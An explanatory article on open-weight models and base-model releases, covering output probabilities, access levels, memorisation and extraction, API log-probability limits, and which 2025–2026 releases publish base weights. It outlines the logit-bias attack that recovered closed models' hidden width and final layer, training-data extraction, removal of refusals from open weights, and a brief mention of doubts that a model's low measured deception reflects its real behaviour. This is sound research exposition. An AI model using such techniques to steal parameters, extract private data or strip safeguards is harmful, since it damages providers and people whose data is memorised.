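# Open-weight models and base model releases: what they give safety researchers and what they risk

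## Weights, base models and levels of access

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion of them. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with the right hardware can download and run these open-weight models. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people use their models only through an app or a programming interface (API), which makes them closed models.

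Pretraining on huge collections of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. A developer can publish the weights of the assistant, the base model or both. The choice matters to safety researchers because weights let them take measurements they can't take from chat replies, and because the base model is the closest thing they have to a record of what the network learned in pretraining. It also matters to everyone else, because developers can't recall weights that others have already copied.

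### How a model produces text

The process starts with a tokenizer, a program that cuts the text into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Most English words make one token each, but other languages split more finely: Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, give a German title whose 12 words become 27 tokens. The network converts each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through its layers, and ends with one score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the logit. It can be any number, positive or negative, so a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

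pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + … + exp(uₙ))

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin apply this to the text "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary reduced to four words. The exponentials of the four logits add up to about 7.49, and dividing each word's exponential by that total gives that word's probability.

| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
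|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| the | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| your | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The full set of probabilities is called the output distribution. The software around the network picks one token from it. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "your" comes up about one time in seven. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, and a value below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, as the last column shows. The software then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the network produces a special token that ends the reply.

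The text on the screen is one sample from a distribution that the user never sees. A user who sees the word "all" cannot tell whether its probability was 0.44 or 0.99. Sampling the same prompt many times gives an estimate of that probability, but a poor one for rare outputs.

The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" then follows with probability 0.77, the pair has probability 0.34. These products shrink fast, to roughly 10⁻¹⁵ for fifty tokens at one half each, so researchers instead add the logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities. In the example, −0.82 and −0.26 add up to −1.08, the logarithm of 0.34.

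### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, the network processes text from the web, books and reference works, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty at each position is minus the log-probability of the token that actually came next. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, which raises the probability the network assigns to the training text.

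A base model is good at continuing documents and bad at following instructions. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT models, in which the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" led the model to continue "The small dog crossed the road." A post-trained model would reply "Le petit chien". The model was working as trained, since a sentence about a dog is a plausible continuation of that text. A base model can still answer questions if the prompt makes an answer the likely continuation. For example, if a prompt starts with "Q:", asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:", then "Charles" is a probable next token, because the training data contain many lists of questions with their answers.

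Post-training usually has several stages. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model further on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, they show the model a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt and adjust the weights to make the preferred one more likely. Models learn much of their refusal of harmful requests at this stage. Many developers add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, to improve reasoning. These stages all change the weights that pretraining produced, so a post-trained model and its base model assign different probabilities to the same text.

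A commercial product adds further layers that are not in the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists hidden system prompts (instructions the provider places before the user's text), output filters, web search and undisclosed decoding settings. A researcher who sees a chatbot refuse a request cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter.

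### Six levels of access

How much of this machinery a researcher can reach varies a good deal. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Their subject is what companies should show to outside evaluators before a release. For the publication of weights a slightly different division is more useful:

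1. Text only. The researcher sends prompts and reads replies, which is enough to show that a system can do a thing at least once.
2. Text with a few log-probabilities. The API also returns the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, so that one query replaces many rounds of sampling.
3. Hosted fine-tuning. The researcher supplies examples and the provider trains a copy of the model on them, on its own servers, which can bring out behaviour that the ordinary version does not show.
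4. Downloadable post-trained weights. The researcher can compute the whole output distribution, inspect and alter the network's internal states, and retrain the model in any way.
5. Base weights as well. The researcher can compare the model before and after post-training, and so separate the effects of the two phases.
6. Training data and intermediate checkpoints as well. The researcher can look up whether a text was in the training data, and can use the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) to find out when the model learned it.

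An open-weight model with its training data and training code also public is a fully open model; the OLMo and Pythia families are examples.

Another weakness of text-only access is that the model may change. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could tell prime numbers from others, in which performance shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Providers also retire old models, and nobody can then repeat the experiments done on them. A downloaded copy stays the same for as long as someone keeps it.

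Log-probabilities from an API are of limited help. Some commercial providers return them only for the top few tokens and others return none, according to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026). Either way, a researcher can't get the probability of a particular unlikely token. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, two early models, that has offered full distributions or the probabilities of tokens the user chooses. Providers have some reason to be careful, because outsiders can infer details of a model's size and architecture from log-probabilities, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

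Researchers who can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Release* that running Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, worth about $200,000, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. Models of around 8 billion weights can run on a personal computer. Researchers without their own hardware can rent it.

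Companies don't have to grant these levels of access in order. A company can publish a base model but keep the product it builds on that model closed. It can also give selected researchers some of the deeper kinds of access, including access to internal states, through a special interface while keeping the weights on its servers. This is called structured access, and in principle it could provide much of what the later levels provide.

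Risk changes most between hosted fine-tuning and download. As Solaiman and colleagues note, a provider that runs the model can monitor use, limit it and block a user. Once weights are public, according to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, users can modify the model beyond anything the developer intended, including by training away its refusals. They can also run it on their own machines, which protects confidential data but hides misuse. NTIA adds that the developer can no longer see or control how the model is used, because a copy removed from one website can circulate through others. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party can shut down.

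### Memorisation and extraction

Pretraining raises the probability of the training text. The network mostly does not store that text, but it comes close to doing so for some passages. A model has memorised a particular training text when its weights encode the text so that the model can reproduce it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes memorisation in terms of the output distribution. The model assigns the passage an unusually high probability, which indicates that the weights hold information about that passage. Extraction is a narrower term for getting the model to output memorised text.

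The standard test for memorization splits a training passage in two, gives the model the first part and checks whether it produces the second. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) calls a string extractable if the model, given the words that preceded it in the training data, produces it by greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789" in this way, the number is extractable. Researchers commonly use 50 tokens for each part, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes.

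A model can memorise a passage that is practically impossible to extract by sampling. Cooper and colleagues consider a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. That can be far higher than the probability the model gives comparable unseen text, and so count as evidence of memorisation. Yet someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of generating the passage at least once. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. A researcher with the weights can compute the passage's probability directly.

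The opposite mistake is to treat every match as proof of memorisation. A capable assistant will repeat any sentence on request, whether or not it was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues also tried a subtler method from earlier work, in which a program searches for a short prompt that makes the model output a chosen sentence. It worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. The method therefore cannot show that the model memorised the Gretzky line, though it may well have. Their remedy is to run the same procedure on similar text that the model cannot have seen, and to claim memorisation only where the training text scores higher than that baseline allows.

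*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. The wide range probably reflects differences in models and methods as much as memorisation itself, since tests that use greedy decoding miss much of the memorised text that probability calculations find. Text that occurs many times in the training data is more likely to be memorised.

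*The Files are in the Computer* (2024) makes the legal argument that memorised data are in the model whether or not anyone has found a prompt that extracts them, and that extraction measures them only indirectly. If so, a developer who publishes weights also releases the memorised text, including passages nobody has yet thought to look for.

How much memorisation matters for safety depends on the text. Personal data are the most obvious concern, because web collections contain phone numbers and email addresses, and filters miss some of them. Copyrighted text is more a legal problem than a safety problem, but litigants now cite this research in court, and the methods are the same for any text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) observes that a model may memorise parts of one plaintiff's work and nothing of another's, so general statements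 about "the training data" do little to settle a particular case.

A less visible problem is that a model may have seen the test questions in training. Its score may then reflect recall rather than ability, and an evaluator who does not know the training data cannot easily tell. Tests of behaviour have the same problem. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo, an outside evaluator, raised this kind of doubt about the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

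The weights may also retain content from hazardous documents, such as technical texts on pathogens that the pretraining data filters missed. Post-training can teach a model to refuse questions about these documents, but their content may still be in the weights. Whether that content would be of real use to anyone is a separate empirical question.

For each level of access, the questions are what research it permits and what risk publication at that level creates. The relevant risk is marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what existing models and other sources, such as search engines, already make possible. NTIA adopts this standard and adds that one unsafe open model does not make it wise to release another. It also acknowledges that, even under this standard, proof that a model's weights should have stayed private may arrive only after their release, because most of the evidence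 comes from models that are already public.

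## What full output probabilities let a researcher compute

With the weights, a researcher can compute the probability of any text, including text the model would almost never write. Several research methods depend on this, and researchers can't do it with most closed models.

### The probability of a chosen text

The sum of log-probabilities from the previous section is the chain rule of probability in logarithmic form:

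log P(x) = Σ log P(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1})

The log-probability of a continuation is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. For example, if the three tokens of a continuation have probabilities 0.5, 0.001 and 0.9, their natural logarithms are −0.69, −6.91 and −0.11. These add up to −7.71, so the continuation has a probability of 0.00045.

A researcher can get the probability of each token in a chosen continuation from a single pass through the model, however unlikely the text is, without generating anything. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, computes a next-token distribution at every position of its input at once, as it does in pretraining. The researcher feeds in the prompt and the continuation together and looks up, at each position, the probability of the token that comes next.

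A researcher who sees only text has to sample replies until the continuation appears, which happens about once in 2,200 replies. An interface that lists the most likely tokens is better, because the researcher can submit the prompt, then the prompt plus the continuation's first token, and so on, reading the next token's probability off the list each time. But the middle token, at 0.001, may well be missing from the list. The researcher then knows only that it is no likelier than the last token listed, which gives an upper limit on the continuation's probability but no lower limit.

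OpenAI's API used to offer a way round this. A setting called "echo" returned the user's prompt along with the reply, and users who also requested log-probabilities could score any text they supplied. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI stopped allowing this combination in 2023.

### What a short list of tokens leaves out

Suppose two models give the following probabilities to the five tokens in a tiny vocabulary, and that the interface returns the top two.

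| Token | Model A | Model B | Visible through the interface | A × ln(A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | no | 0.230 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | no | 0 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | no | −0.023 |

Through the interface the models look identical, yet token 3 is ten times likelier in model A. The last column adds up to about 0.21, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

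D(A‖B) = Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

KL divergence is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. A divergence of 0.21 nats means that each token drawn from model A adds, on average, 0.21 nats of evidence that the model is A rather than B. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 3 nats, or about 15 draws.

So in this case a patient user could tell the models apart by sampling. Sampling becomes impractical when the models differ only on rare tokens. If tokens 3 and 5 had probabilities of 0.00001 and 0.000001, swapped between the models as before, the divergence would be about 0.00002 nats, and reaching the same odds would take about 145,000 draws. Safety researchers are often interested in rare tokens, for example when one begins a compliant answer to a request the model nearly always refuses.

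### Uses of the full distribution

To test whether a language model has learned a rule of grammar, linguists take a correct sentence and a copy with one error and check which the model gives a higher probability. Michaelov and colleagues regard this as the most reliable test of whether a model can generate grammatical text. Researchers with only a chat interface can instead show the model both sentences and ask which is correct, but that tests whether it can answer questions about language. Larger and more heavily fine-tuned models have an advantage at answering such questions, so this method may overstate how good closed models are.

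Their other example concerns knowledge of the physical world. A camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something. "Leaves" would be odd but workable, and "water" would be impossible. A model's top guess may be neither word, so a researcher learns more by checking whether it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water".

The method also works for refusals. A researcher can submit a harmful request and compare the probability of the opening words of a refusal with that of the opening words of an answer. Two models may both refuse every time under greedy decoding, but if one refuses with a probability of 0.99 and the other with 0.6, the second is much closer to failing. The candidate texts should be about equally long, since each extra token lowers a text's total probability.

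Researchers can also use log-probabilities as a measure of a model's confidence. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a Google tutorial, gives the example of a model classifying a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant as positive, neutral or negative. "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.02, or a probability of 98%, and "Positive" is second at 0.8%. A developer could accept only answers above 90%, or send a case to a person when the top two are close. A short list of the top log-probabilities is enough here because there are only three possible answers.

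Medical diagnosis, an example from Michaelov and colleagues, is harder. A doctor would want to know how likely the model considers the second and third diagnoses, which may not begin with any token on the list. The doctor could ask the model to state its confidence, but the figure it generates may not match its output distribution. Even the true probability measures only how likely the model is to write a given diagnosis, so someone still has to check, on cases with known answers, whether diagnoses given at 90% are right nine times in ten.

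Text-only access is least useful for measuring rare harmful outputs. If a model gives dangerous instructions in one reply out of a million, a tester needs about three million replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Ten thousand clean replies only rule out rates above roughly 3 in 10,000, and that limit is too high for a product that answers millions of requests a day. A researcher with the weights can write a harmful reply and compute its probability directly.

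A harmful answer can be worded in countless ways, so adding up the probabilities of the wordings a researcher thinks of gives only a lower limit on the true rate, possibly one far below it. A statistical method called importance sampling can estimate the rate itself. The researcher alters a copy of the model, for instance by fine-tuning it, so that it often produces harmful replies, and then samples from the copy. Each harmful reply x gets a weight of P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is its probability under the original model and Q(x) is its probability under the copy. Harmless replies get a weight of zero. The average weight across all samples estimates the original model's rate of harmful replies. If half the samples are harmful and those have an average weight of 0.000002, the estimate is one in a million.

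This can reduce the number of samples needed from millions to thousands, but only for someone who can compute both probabilities. Over long replies, the weights given to the samples vary enormously, so a few samples can dominate the average. The estimate will also leave out any type of harm that the altered copy almost never produces.

The full distribution also shows how far fine-tuning has moved a model. The researcher runs the original and fine-tuned versions on the same text, computes the KL divergence at each position and averages the results. The positions with the highest values show where training had the most effect. If the fine-tuned model generated the text, the chain rule applies again, so the divergences along a reply add up, on average, to the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole replies. The versions must share a vocabulary, which a model and its fine-tuned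 descendant usually do. A researcher who has only the top few probabilities can treat all the unlisted tokens as one category, but the result is then a lower bound, which is zero in the five-token example. A small average on ordinary text doesn't rule out a large change on an unusual prompt that wasn't tested.

### What researchers can conclude from closed models

The argument so far is that text-only access makes some measurements impossible or very expensive. Michaelov and colleagues go further, arguing that closed models are unsuitable for most scientific research on language models, even where the text looks sufficient. They are concerned with claims that should hold beyond a single run, which they sort into three kinds: evaluation (what a model does with given inputs), comparison (how models differ), and interpretability (why a model behaves as it does). Three problems threaten such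 claims.

A result about a model is useful only if the same name still refers to the same model later. Commercial products can be silently changed or retired, some providers adapt replies to a user's past conversations, and any component around the model may change without notice. Even small updates matter, because adding pretraining data from similar sources can abruptly change a model's internal workings. A provider could reduce the problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable time and giving credible assurances that it does so. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does all three. OpenAI offers dated versions, but its current reference lists 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5, sixteen months later.

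The credit assignment problem is that a researcher can't tell whether a result came from the model or from the hidden prompts, filters and tools around it. For example, a system with a calculator attached does better at arithmetic than the model alone. If the versioning problem were solved, a researcher could evaluate the product as a whole but couldn't say why it did well.

The information restriction problem, the lack of access to probabilities and internal states, also makes scoring harder. When researchers have only free text, someone has to decide whether each reply is correct, and a correct answer can usually be worded in many ways. Exact matching rejects good answers, automatic similarity scores are noisy, and both human judges and language models used as judges have biases. Researchers avoid these problems when they can compare the probabilities of two fixed answers.

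The verdicts of Michaelov and colleagues for each kind of research goal are as follows.

| Research goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do something | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Produce a solution that others can check | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Evaluate a model | Only in principle, if the version stays fixed | Sufficient |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if the other components are known too | Sufficient |
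| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, if probabilities are also available | Sufficient |
| Explain behaviour from internal states | Insufficient | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

The first row covers a good deal of safety work. A tester who gets a chatbot to give dangerous advice once has shown that the product can do so, whatever its hidden prompt or version number. The validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on which system wrote it. Michaelov and colleagues add a case that doesn't fit the table, arguing that studies of how products affect people should use the products people actually use.

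An obvious objection is that the most capable models are closed. Their answer is that reported performance isn't by itself a good reason to choose a closed model, because the same three problems undermine the performance comparisons. That seems right for a linguist who needs any competent model. It is less convincing for someone studying dangerous capabilities, because these may appear first in the strongest systems and testing a weaker one would reveal little. For that researcher, the argument is a reason to seek better access to closed models and to claim less in the meantime. The three problems also aren't equally serious in every study. For example, thousands of replies collected from one dated version in one week are decent evidence of how that product behaved that week.

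Even with open weights, the test questions may have been in the training data, and large models are still expensive to run, although hosted services help with the cost.

### Why providers restrict probabilities

API providers probably withhold full distributions partly because they are expensive to send. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token of output comes with 100,000 numbers. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) suggests this reason and also mentions misuse. Competitors can use full distributions to train a cheaper imitation of the model, a process called distillation, and other researchers have used them to reconstruct hidden prompts.

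Their paper and one by Carlini and colleagues from the same month identified another leak, which comes from the last step of the network. Before it produces logits, the model reduces the text so far to a list of numbers. The length of this list is the model's width, which is 4,096 in the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA. The final layer multiplies the list by a fixed table of weights to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary.

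The logits therefore can't vary freely. In a toy model with a width of one and a vocabulary of three tokens, every possible set of logits lies on a single line in three-dimensional space. In a model with a width of 4,096, they all lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace of a much larger space. If someone collects outputs for many different prompts, each new output after the first 4,096 will be a combination of earlier ones, and the point where this starts reveals the width. Rounding errors blur that point slightly, so in practice researchers put the outputs in a matrix and look for a sharp drop in its singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary in each independent direction.

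Carlini and colleagues first tried this on open models whose width they knew. For a Pythia model with a width of 2,048, they got 2,047. For the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768, they got 757 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, they then tried it on closed models. They found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, two older models, and OpenAI confirmed both. For under $20, they also recovered the whole final layer of each, up to a linear transformation that cannot be determined from the outputs.

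OpenAI's API returned only the top five tokens at the time, so they needed a way to get at the rest. They used a setting called logit bias, which adds a number chosen by the user to a token's logit before softmax. The setting exists so that developers can ban or favour particular words, but a large bias also pushes an unlikely token into the visible list. Softmax divides every exponential by the same total, and that total cancels when one compares two tokens in the same reply:

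uᵢ − uⱼ = log p′ᵢ − log p′ⱼ − b

Here b is the bias on token i, token j has no bias, and p′ are the probabilities the API returns. In the four-word example from the previous section, "that" had a logit of −0.5 and "all" a logit of 1.2. With a bias of 5 on "that", the API returns probabilities of 0.93 for "that" and 0.034 for "all", and their logarithms differ by 3.3. Subtracting 5 gives −1.7, the true difference between the logits. Since "all" has a probability of 0.44 without the bias, "that" must have a probability of 0.44 × e^(−1.7), or 0.08.

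Two queries were thus enough to get the probability of any single token, which would have served many of the research uses above. For a full distribution, Finlayson and colleagues estimate 25,000 calls if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the API returns the top five, or about 800 once someone has mapped the model's subspace.

Finlayson and colleagues applied their version of the method to nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They took the true width to be 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would push the count up. They then inferred around 7 billion active parameters, which is a guess based on their guess about the width. OpenAI plans to shut down this version of gpt-3.5-turbo on 23 October 2026, after which nobody outside the company can repeat the test. Carlini and colleagues also measured the width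 of two gpt-3.5-turbo models, and OpenAI confirmed their numbers, but they didn't publish them at OpenAI's request.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from learning one layer, and no obvious way to extend the attack to the others. They presented the attack as proof that outsiders can steal some of a commercial model's parameters. OpenAI and Google nevertheless changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Among other defences, the paper suggests forbidding logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query, since having both makes the attack ten times cheaper.

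Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers should regard this openness as a feature, because the subspace identifies the model. In their test, an output from one training checkpoint of a small Pythia model fitted that checkpoint's subspace but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it. An outsider could therefore detect unannounced updates and tell roughly what kind they were. If the logits change but the subspace does not, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace changes as well, the provider has retrained the final layer too. This would partly solve the versioning problem, so providers that restrict probabilities to protect their designs also remove one of the few ways researchers could check that a model had stayed the same.

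### What the main interfaces return in 2026

According to *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's current reference for one of its main interfaces, users can request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position of the reply. If the token the model chose is outside the top 20, the API reports its log-probability as −9999, a placeholder meaning only "very unlikely". Support also varies by model, especially among reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering.

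In practice, support for log-probabilities is less clear. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when asked for more than one. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 was returning 20 and GPT-5.4 mini was failing. Some models in the series returned a message that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. If that rule still applies, it would exclude GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, because users can't switch off its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *model guidance*. They can switch it off in the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

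Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. Dong explains that users get the log-probability of each token the model chose and of up to 20 alternatives. A developer on Google's forum has since complained, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, that a newer interface lacks the option.

Anthropic is the most restrictive of the three. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer for calling Claude with software written for OpenAI's API, which ignores requests for log-probabilities and logit bias. With recent models, the layer also rejects any temperature below 1 and any top-p value other than 0.99. Top-p limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to the given share. A temperature of 1 suits a researcher who wants to estimate the model's own probabilities, but if top-p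 works in the usual way, the least likely tokens, which share the last 1% at each step, never appear, so sampling can't show how probable they were.

The OpenAI and Google figures cover only tokens in the model's own replies. They can help a developer decide whether to trust an answer, but a researcher can't use them to score other text.

### Limits of the calculation

Even with the weights, the probabilities depend somewhat on how one runs the model. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and different chips and software add numbers in different orders, so the last digits differ. Finlayson and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's API returned several slightly different sets of probabilities for the same query and suspected that different hardware was the cause. Quantization, which stores each weight in 8 or 4 bits to save memory, has a larger effect. Many people run open-weight models in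 this form, and a quantized model is strictly speaking a different model from the original.

These errors can add up over a long text. An error of 0.01 nats per token in the same direction adds up to 10 nats over a thousand tokens, which changes the text's probability by a factor of about 22,000. Errors in random directions would mostly cancel, leaving about 0.3 nats. Errors of this size don't matter when two sentences have very different probabilities, but for a close comparison the researcher should repeat the calculation at higher precision. Michaelov and colleagues recommend reporting the hardware and software in any case.

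Reasoning models present a more basic difficulty. Such a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before its answer, and the answer's probability depends on what it wrote. The probability of answer y to question x is then a sum over every possible chain of reasoning r:

P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

There are far too many reasoning chains to list, so the researcher has to sample some and average the answer's probability across them. The weights still help because they let the researcher compute the exact probability of the answer after each sampled chain, whereas a text-only user sees just one answer per chain. If four chains lead to probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.05 and 0.85 for the same answer, the estimate is 0.65. Counting answers from four replies could give only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

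The probability of an answer that appears only after an unusual line of reasoning remains hard to estimate, because the sample may not contain that reasoning. The researcher could score the answer straight after the question, but that measures how the model behaves without thinking first, which may be quite different. With closed models, the researcher may not even be able to average over sampled chains of reasoning, because that requires the reasoning text. Anthropic leaves Claude's reasoning out of replies through its compatibility layer, and its own API offers summaries, which aren't the text the model's answer depended on.

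## Which releases include the base model

The calculations described so far work on any published weights, but comparing a model before and after post-training also requires the base model, which developers don't always publish. In the table, "none listed" means that the developer's model card (the document that accompanies published weights) and download lists show no base model. The developer may still publish one later, so "none listed" doesn't prove that it decided to withhold the model.

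| Release | Date | Post-trained weights | Base weights | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not public; 15.5 trillion tokens | MIT with an added condition |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Yes, two sizes | None listed | Not public | Apache 2.0 and a usage policy |
| OLMo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | November 2025 | Yes | Yes | Public | Apache 2.0 |
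| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | January 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not public | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | Yes, two sizes | Yes, both sizes | Not public; over 32 trillion tokens | MIT |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab) | July 2026 | Yes, two sizes | None listed | Not public; general description only | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | Yes | None listed | Not public | Kimi K3 License |
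| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek) | September 2026 | Yes | Scores reported, no download listed | Not public; 45 trillion tokens | MIT |

### What the developers published

The largest base model in the table is V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 1.6 trillion weights. According to NVIDIA (2026), it appeared on Hugging Face, the site where most developers put their weights, on 23 April. DeepSeek also released the smaller V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights, and published a base and a post-trained version of each model. A researcher who finds an effect of post-training in V4-Flash can therefore check whether it also occurs in a model more than five times as large.

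DeepSeek called the April release a preview and replaced the post-trained V4-Pro in August. According to Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, which reproduces DeepSeek's card, the new version has the preview's structure plus a module that speeds up generation. The shared structure doesn't show whether DeepSeek trained the August model from V4-Pro-Base or from the April assistant. A researcher comparing the August model with the April base would want to know which.

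DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash, released in September, from scratch, so the V4 base models can't serve as its "before" version. DeepSeek certainly has a base model for it internally. AMAImedia's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, another copy of a DeepSeek card, gives benchmark scores for "DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-Base" but no download link. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, lists the September weights and an October update but no base model. That omission is weak evidence that the base model wasn't released, because people who serve chatbots rarely need one.

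Moonshot AI, also Chinese, has become less open with its base models. Its K2 collection, *Kimi-K2* (2025), includes a base model from July 2025 and three post-trained versions, one of which reasons at length. The company also published base and post-trained versions of Kimi Linear, a small model with 48 billion weights (Moonshot AI, *Kimi Linear 48B A3B Base*). For K3, however, the release announcement listed only one planned set of weights. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, describes one post-trained model with 2.8 trillion weights and doesn't mention a base version. K3 uses an attention mechanism from Kimi Linear, so researchers can study that mechanism in the small base model, but they can't use it to study the knowledge K3 acquired in pretraining.

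OpenAI offers two gpt-oss reasoning models of different sizes. It also offers two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which it fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content according to a written policy. Researchers can compare each safeguard model with the gpt-oss model it came from, but all four are post-trained, so none is a base model. Outsiders have since tried to make gpt-oss behave like a base model, but a model altered this way is not the original.

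Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, describes two downloads of Inkling in its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Both are the same post-trained model at different numerical precision. Within two days of the release, a user asked for the base weights on the model's Hugging Face page. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), which the site later updated to cover Inkling-Small, still lists only post-trained versions of both sizes.

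The record is patchier for other developers. In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, Raschka (2026) reviewed ten releases from January and February 2026, including Z.ai's GLM-5, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Arcee AI's Trinity Large. He lists a base download only for Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model from Cohere. But his subject is network design, so the other releases may have base weights he doesn't mention, as Trinity does. inclusionAI's *Ling-2.6-1T-base* shows that another very large Chinese model had a base version available by June 2026.

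### The reasons developers give

Developers rarely explain why they release or withhold base models. In the clearest exchange, a Hugging Face thread titled *base model*, the user ehartford asked the Chinese company MiniMax for base weights. MiniMax replied that it didn't have "this plan at the moment" and closed the thread without giving a reason.

OpenAI says it publishes weights so that users can run the models on their own machines, keep their data there, and fine-tune. These reasons all apply to a post-trained model, and OpenAI's help page doesn't mention a base version. Thinking Machines Lab likewise says it released Inkling to support research, fine-tuning and use in other companies' products. DeepSeek lists its base models among the V4 downloads without comment.

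Raschka noticed that Arcee compared its base model with GLM-4.5's, which was older by then. He assumed that Arcee had few newer base models to choose from because many companies now share only their fine-tuned models. His assumption fits several rows of the table, but he didn't count releases.

Low demand is another possible reason. In late May 2026, DeepSeek's Hugging Face collection showed about 12,000 downloads for V4-Flash-Base and 11,000 for V4-Pro-Base, against 1.7 million and 3 million for the post-trained versions, so the base models made up well under 1% of the total. Download counts are a poor measure of scientific value, since a laboratory may download a model once and write several papers about it, while an automated system may download the same files every day. But a company would still see these counts when deciding which models to prepare and support.

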